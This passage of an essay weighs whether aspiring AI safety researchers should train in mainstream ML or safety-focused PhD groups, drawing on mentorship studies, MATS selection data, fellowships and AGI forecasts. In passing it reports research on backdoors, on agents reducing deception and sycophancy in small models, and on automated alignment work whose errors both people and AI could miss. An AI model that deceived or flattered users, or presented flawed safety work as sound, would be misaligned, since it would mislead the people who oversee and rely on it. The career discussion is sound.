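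At Stanford and Toronto, safety work has developed around established ML researchers. In 2020, Gleave was already recommending Dorsa Sadigh and Chelsea Finn at Stanford, and Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud at Toronto. Duvenaud had shared a best-paper award at NeurIPS in 2018 for work on a new kind of neural network. 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* lists others, such as Jacob Andreas at MIT, Martin Wattenberg at Harvard and Ellie Pavlick at Brown, who are all well known in mainstream ML or language research.

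An applicant with an offer from one of these groups can get good ML training while working among people who care about safety. Fewer applicants therefore now face the choice between the two that readers took from Leike's advice. But places in these groups are hard to get. A commenter on the 2024 post put the acceptance rate at about 10 per cent for a set of British doctoral programmes that includes one in safe and trusted AI at King's College London. Someone whose only offers are from a strong mainstream group and a weak safety group still has to choose.

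### Learning about safety in a mainstream group

A student who chooses the mainstream group can get some of the missing judgment elsewhere. Gleave and colleagues suggest a reading group in which one member studies a safety researcher's agenda in depth and defends it, and then everyone else argues about it. Criticism is easier to take when nobody in the group wrote the agenda. They also suggest keeping a list of project ideas, writing up the best in a page or two, and asking safety researchers whether the theory of impact makes sense and other ML researchers whether the project is feasible and technically interesting.

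Their timetable is close to Leike's switching rule. New students work on other people's projects, including projects unrelated to safety, while they learn to run experiments and write papers. After a year or two, they move to their own ideas. By then, the reading and the comments should have given them some worth testing.

Casper suggested learning a new area by reading 40 or 50 papers on one subfield, taking notes on all of them, and then producing something, such as a survey or a research proposal. He said he would trade any class he had ever taken for one of these exercises. Students can also intern with a company's safety team or visit another university. Gleave thought the AI Safety Camp, which forms teams to work on a mentor's project, was a good option for PhD students who wanted to move towards safety, though its mentors were fairly hands-off.

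The student has to do all of this on their own initiative, for years, while supervisors and reviewers reward other things. If the MIT student is right about academic incentives, the people who most need a reading group will have stopped going. In a group where colleagues already care about safety, the conversations happen without anyone organising them.

However, a student in a mainstream group may already be doing useful safety work. 80,000 Hours notes that much relevant academic research does not carry a safety label, including work on interpretability, adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) and backdoor learning (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). Casper told the panel that an explicit safety paper often differs from other papers only in framing and emphasis. This probably understates the difference, since framing affects which experiment a researcher runs next,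 but it is still a reason for applicants to read a group's papers before ruling it out.

Applicants should look just as closely at groups that do use the safety label. In 2020 Gleave warned that internships at safety labs could be worse preparation for PhD applications than other ML internships, because the field was young, mentors had less time and papers were harder to publish. 80,000 Hours gives the same warning, but Gleave reviewed its guide, so its warning is not really independent. The shortage of mentors has presumably eased as the field has grown. Even a well-known safety group can lack basic facilities. Rachel Freedman, then a PhD student at CHAI, told the 2021 panel that her department at Berkeley had for a while not had enough desks for everyone, and that there had been no usable Wi-Fi for most of that semester.

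## Evidence on the points of disagreement

No published study seems to have followed students from mainstream ML groups and from safety-focused groups to see who went on to do better safety research. The existing evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from other sciences or from programmes that choose their participants carefully.

### Mentors in other sciences

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied 37,157 mentors and students who published in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics or physics between 1960 and 2017. Good mentors attract good students, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of mentoring with the students' own talent. To reduce this problem, they compared mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who did not but were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. They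 took the prize as a sign of a skill that the winners already had but that their records did not yet show. They counted only the prizewinners' students who had graduated before the prize.

After adjustment for other differences, the students of future prizewinners had about 2.1 times the comparison students' odds of winning a prize themselves, and 1.4 times their odds of election to the US National Academy of Sciences. The two groups had found first jobs at universities of similar rank, so they were probably about equally promising at the start.

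Students also did better if they worked on different topics from their mentor. Ma and colleagues measured what students went on to study rather than which groups they chose, so this finding doesn't show that a mentor's topic hardly matters. An independent-minded student may be more likely both to leave the mentor's topic and to win prizes.

The study also found that students tended to do worse the more students their mentor had, and that a mentor's earlier students did better than later ones. This fits Leike's preference for a supervisor who has time, and it suggests that being one of a new professor's first students need not be a disadvantage. Comparing citation counts won't help an applicant find the best mentors, because the future prizewinners had the same counts as everyone else in their group. Talking to a supervisor's students is more likely to help.

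The advantage of studying under a future prizewinner took about ten years after graduation to appear. Until then, these students averaged 28 citations a year, against 37 for the students they were compared with. Someone who finished a PhD in 2032 would wait until about 2042 for the advantage. ML moves faster than most sciences, so the delay may be shorter there, but the sample included no computer scientists.

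Prizes are also a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer, and they depend partly on who nominates whom. Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize and found a similar gap. This makes it less likely that the students benefited from their mentor's fame, though a famous mentor can still nominate a former student after ten years.

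A postdoctoral mentor may matter more than the PhD supervisor. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) analysed 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained both as graduate students and as postdocs, and found that postdoctoral mentors influenced their success more than graduate mentors did. If AI is similar, a student can learn ML from one mentor and safety from the next without losing much. But the sample leaves out everyone who went straight from a PhD into a job, as many AI researchers do.

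### What safety employers ask for

In 2018 DeepMind wanted research scientists with an ML PhD or similar experience, and its requirements have not changed much. Google DeepMind's undated job notice *Research Scientist Alignment* requires a PhD in a technical field "or equivalent practical experience" and lists experience of alignment research as an advantage. Its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent and three years of work in software or ML. *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), for a more senior post, requires a PhD or equivalent, six years in ML and at least one publication, and lists five years in safety as preferred.

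Anthropic asks for less formal education for some roles than for others. For the London *Research Engineer / Scientist* post on its Alignment Science team, it asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent, significant engineering experience, some empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety. For another role, training models to be more honest and less harmful, it asks for a master's degree or PhD, or equivalent experience.

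At DeepMind, technical experience gets someone considered, and safety experience is a bonus that seems to count for more in senior posts. None of these listed requirements mentions the kind of group an applicant trained in. But companies can choose among many people who meet the minimum, so safety experience may often decide who gets the job.

MATS, a fellowship that places people with AI safety researchers for about three months, has published an unsigned analysis of its selection data (MATS, 2026), which provides better evidence on whom those researchers pick. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers. A language model scored applicants for the empirical track on research skill, ML engineering, software engineering, mathematics and soft skills. The model reduced the research score by 15 or 40 per cent if the applicant's experience was not closely related to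 the mentor's work.

MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* covers 480 applicants who reached the final stage, 65 of whom were wanted by at least one mentor. The weights that best predicted the mentors' choices were 57 per cent for research skill, 23 per cent for mathematics, 15 per cent for software engineering, 5 per cent for soft skills and zero for ML engineering.

This is weaker evidence against putting ML skill first than it appears, because MATS had already used the ML engineering score to decide who reached the final stage, so the remaining applicants probably differed less on it. The most important score was for research skill, which is what Leike wanted people to get from a PhD. The data provide little evidence about how much a safety topic helped, because MATS used its judgement to decide how much to discount less relevant experience, and changing those discounts barely affected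 the predictions.

Contacts in the field may help more. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors wanted 19.6 per cent of applicants who had a referee from a safety organisation, against 11.3 per cent of those with an academic referee in AI or ML. These are raw rates, and people who know someone at a safety organisation probably differ in other ways too. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of kinds of safety activity an applicant had taken part in was barely better than chance as a predictor, scoring 0.525 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

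Research taste also seems to matter separately from technical skill. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 finalists who took a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Mentors wanted 47 per cent of those with the top grade and 12 per cent of those with the lowest. The test predicted mentors' choices about as well as the combined skills score did, yet the two scores had a correlation of only 0.03. The correlation would probably be higher among all applicants, since MATS had already removed most people with low skills scores. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that taste comes automatically with technical training.

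It is less clear that mentors choose the right people. A coding test predicted admission to MATS in three cohorts but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the application measures together explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in those ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. Applicants can use selection data to learn how to get in, but the data are a weak guide to what makes a good safety researcher.

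### Fellowships and famous careers

Fellowships now offer a way into safety research without a PhD. Anthropic says its four-month fellowship requires no PhD, ML experience or published papers. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, over 65 per cent have published work from the fellowship, and over 35 per cent of past fellows have joined the company full-time. Leike recommends the programme on its application page. Fellows choose from projects that Anthropic's researchers propose, so they get more practice at carrying out research than at deciding what to research.

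MATS advertises similar success, with about 80 per cent of alumni working directly in AI safety or security, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. An earlier account, *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, covers 36 people who stayed on for extra months of research. Within five months of finishing, 61 per cent were working full-time on safety. But only 6 per cent were at technical safety organisations, while a third were doing independent research, the path Leike had warned against. Another 22 per cent were pursuing a PhD and 17 per cent had not found work.

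These figures don't show what the fellows would have done otherwise. Both programmes select people who are already promising, and Anthropic hires from a group it has had four months to assess. In an opt-in survey of MATS alumni, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé and 24 with professional connections. These are mostly the benefits people hope to get from a PhD group, so a student in a mainstream group could use a fellowship to make the safety contacts the group lacks.

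The biographies of successful researchers are even less informative. Suppose that 1,000 students join mainstream groups and 50 of them become leading safety researchers, while 20 students join safety-focused groups and two of them become leading safety researchers. Then 96 per cent of the leading researchers come from mainstream groups, even though students in safety-focused groups were twice as likely to succeed. Until recently there were very few safety groups, so almost any list of established researchers will make mainstream training look better. Counting only the best-known graduates of a safety group makes safety-focused training look better.

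### Whether there is time for a PhD

Someone who applies in December 2026 will start in autumn 2027. On the timetables Leike gave, they will finish in 2030 or 2031 in Europe and in 2032 or 2033 in the United States.

In November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. By "Minimal AGI" he means, roughly, an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. On his estimate, it will probably arrive before the student is more than a few months into the PhD.

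In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change, and they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a new researcher should still have plenty to do in 2032.

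The two views are compatible, since Legg is forecasting what AI will be able to do and Kapoor and his co-authors are mainly concerned with the consequences. A PhD applicant mainly needs to know how quickly safety research itself will change. AI companies adopt their own tools much faster than hospitals or courts do, and Claude already writes almost all of the research code for Leike's team. An applicant should therefore be wary of relying on slow adoption elsewhere in the economy.

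Leike doubted in 2023 that anyone starting a PhD still had time. A student who began a three-year European PhD that autumn could have finished in autumn 2026, with alignment still unsolved and DeepMind still advertising safety jobs. His warning was too early for that student, but it may not be for students starting now, because AI does much more of the research than it did then.

People usually reply that a PhD student can leave early, often with a master's degree or a job offer, so accepting a place commits them to much less than five years.

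This is a good argument for starting a PhD, but it also makes postponing safety research riskier. A student who leaves after two years of work on mainstream problems will have useful ML skills but no safety research. In a safety-focused group, the same student might leave with a relevant paper and a referee who works in the field.

### What AI leaves for people to do

AI is already very good at improving a known score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or defending a model against adversarial prompts. Each model chose which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time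 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The tasks came with a clear problem and a quick, reliable score, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The human experts also kept an advantage in accounting for random variation. The best of them began by measuring how much their results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Repeating experiments in this way is one of the habits that Gleave says a PhD drills into students.

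Some safety research also consists of improving a known score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

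Only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the results, and their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the contest between agents and people as a direct comparison. But they also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. People's main remaining contribution was to decide which faults mattered and how to measure them.

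AI is weaker at judging proposals that have no score. In the *TASTE* study, Baig and colleagues tested whether models could pick the safety proposal that experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, while another researcher would agree an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Each model's score was uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Newer models have not clearly improved. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which researchers had strong preferences. Nobody ran the proposed projects, so the test cannot show that the researchers were right.

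*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that AI's weaknesses in research go beyond choosing the problem. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of research communities in four areas, including code generation and ML systems. The AI agents' main weakness was in turning research directions into concrete approaches, more than in finding the directions that people were pursuing. A good mainstream group teaches students how to develop such approaches. Matching what people went on to publish is an imperfect test of taste, but expert reviewers also gave the lowest ratings to the AI ideas that no human paper shared.

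People will also need to catch mistakes in research that AI has done. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that some alignment work is so hard to check that people and AI agents could miss the same errors, leading developers to wrongly conclude that a system was safe. Spotting such errors would take both sound experimental habits and an understanding of what the safety claim requires.

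These studies do not clearly favour either kind of group. Their strongest evidence is against spending a PhD raising scores on existing benchmarks, which students can do in either. *TASTE* is a modest reason to prefer a safety-focused group, because students in a mainstream group get little practice at judging safety proposals. But Baig and colleagues tested people already experienced in safety and did not compare where they had trained. Any of these gaps between people and AI could also close before someone starting in 2027 graduates.

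### A choice between two offers

Suppose an applicant has two offers for autumn 2027. One is from a strong mainstream group whose supervisor meets students every week and lets them choose their own projects from the third year. The other is from a safety-focused group whose new supervisor has not yet had a student finish a PhD.

As before, suppose the student produces 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of research in successive years. In the safety-focused group, all 15 units go to safety. In the mainstream group, the student does no safety research for two years and then produces 12(1 + *g*) units of it, where *g* is the fractional gain from better training. Let *q* be the chance that safety research done by people is still useful after the second year. The expected useful output is 3 + 12*q* in the safety-focused group and 12(1 + *g*)*q* in the mainstream group, so the mainstream group is better if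 *g* × *q* is more than a quarter.

If the better training raises output by 40 per cent, the student should choose the mainstream group only if *q* is above about 63 per cent. People might still do useful research after Minimal AGI arrives, so it is too pessimistic to take Legg's estimate to mean that *q* is 35 per cent. A student who did so would need a gain of more than 71 per cent to justify choosing the mainstream group.

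The calculation also leaves out the years after graduation. If the student then does five more years of safety research at the final year's rate, and the benefit of the training lasts, *g* × *q* only has to exceed about 8 per cent, so a 40 per cent gain is enough if *q* is above about 20 per cent. Nobody has measured *g*, but under these assumptions the mainstream offer looks better for anyone who expects a research career of normal length.

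The answer changes if the mainstream supervisor will not allow safety projects. The student would then do no safety research before graduating. Even if *q* were 100 per cent, the training would have to raise later output by more than 60 per cent to make up for this over those five years. The applicant can check this by asking what the supervisor's recent students worked on, since a general promise of freedom may not mean much.

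It also changes if the new supervisor is just as good a teacher, since *g* would then be zero. New supervisors often have few students and more time for each, and in Ma and colleagues' data, having a supervisor with few students and being one of a supervisor's early students were both associated with success. The applicant could ask the supervisor's collaborators how useful the supervisor's comments are, and find out whether experienced ML researchers nearby would help.

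A student who plans to leave after two years for a safety job should probably choose the safety-focused group, provided it teaches them to run experiments properly. A lack of safety contacts is a weaker reason to turn down the mainstream group, because a student there could spend a summer at MATS and return with a mentor who knows their work.
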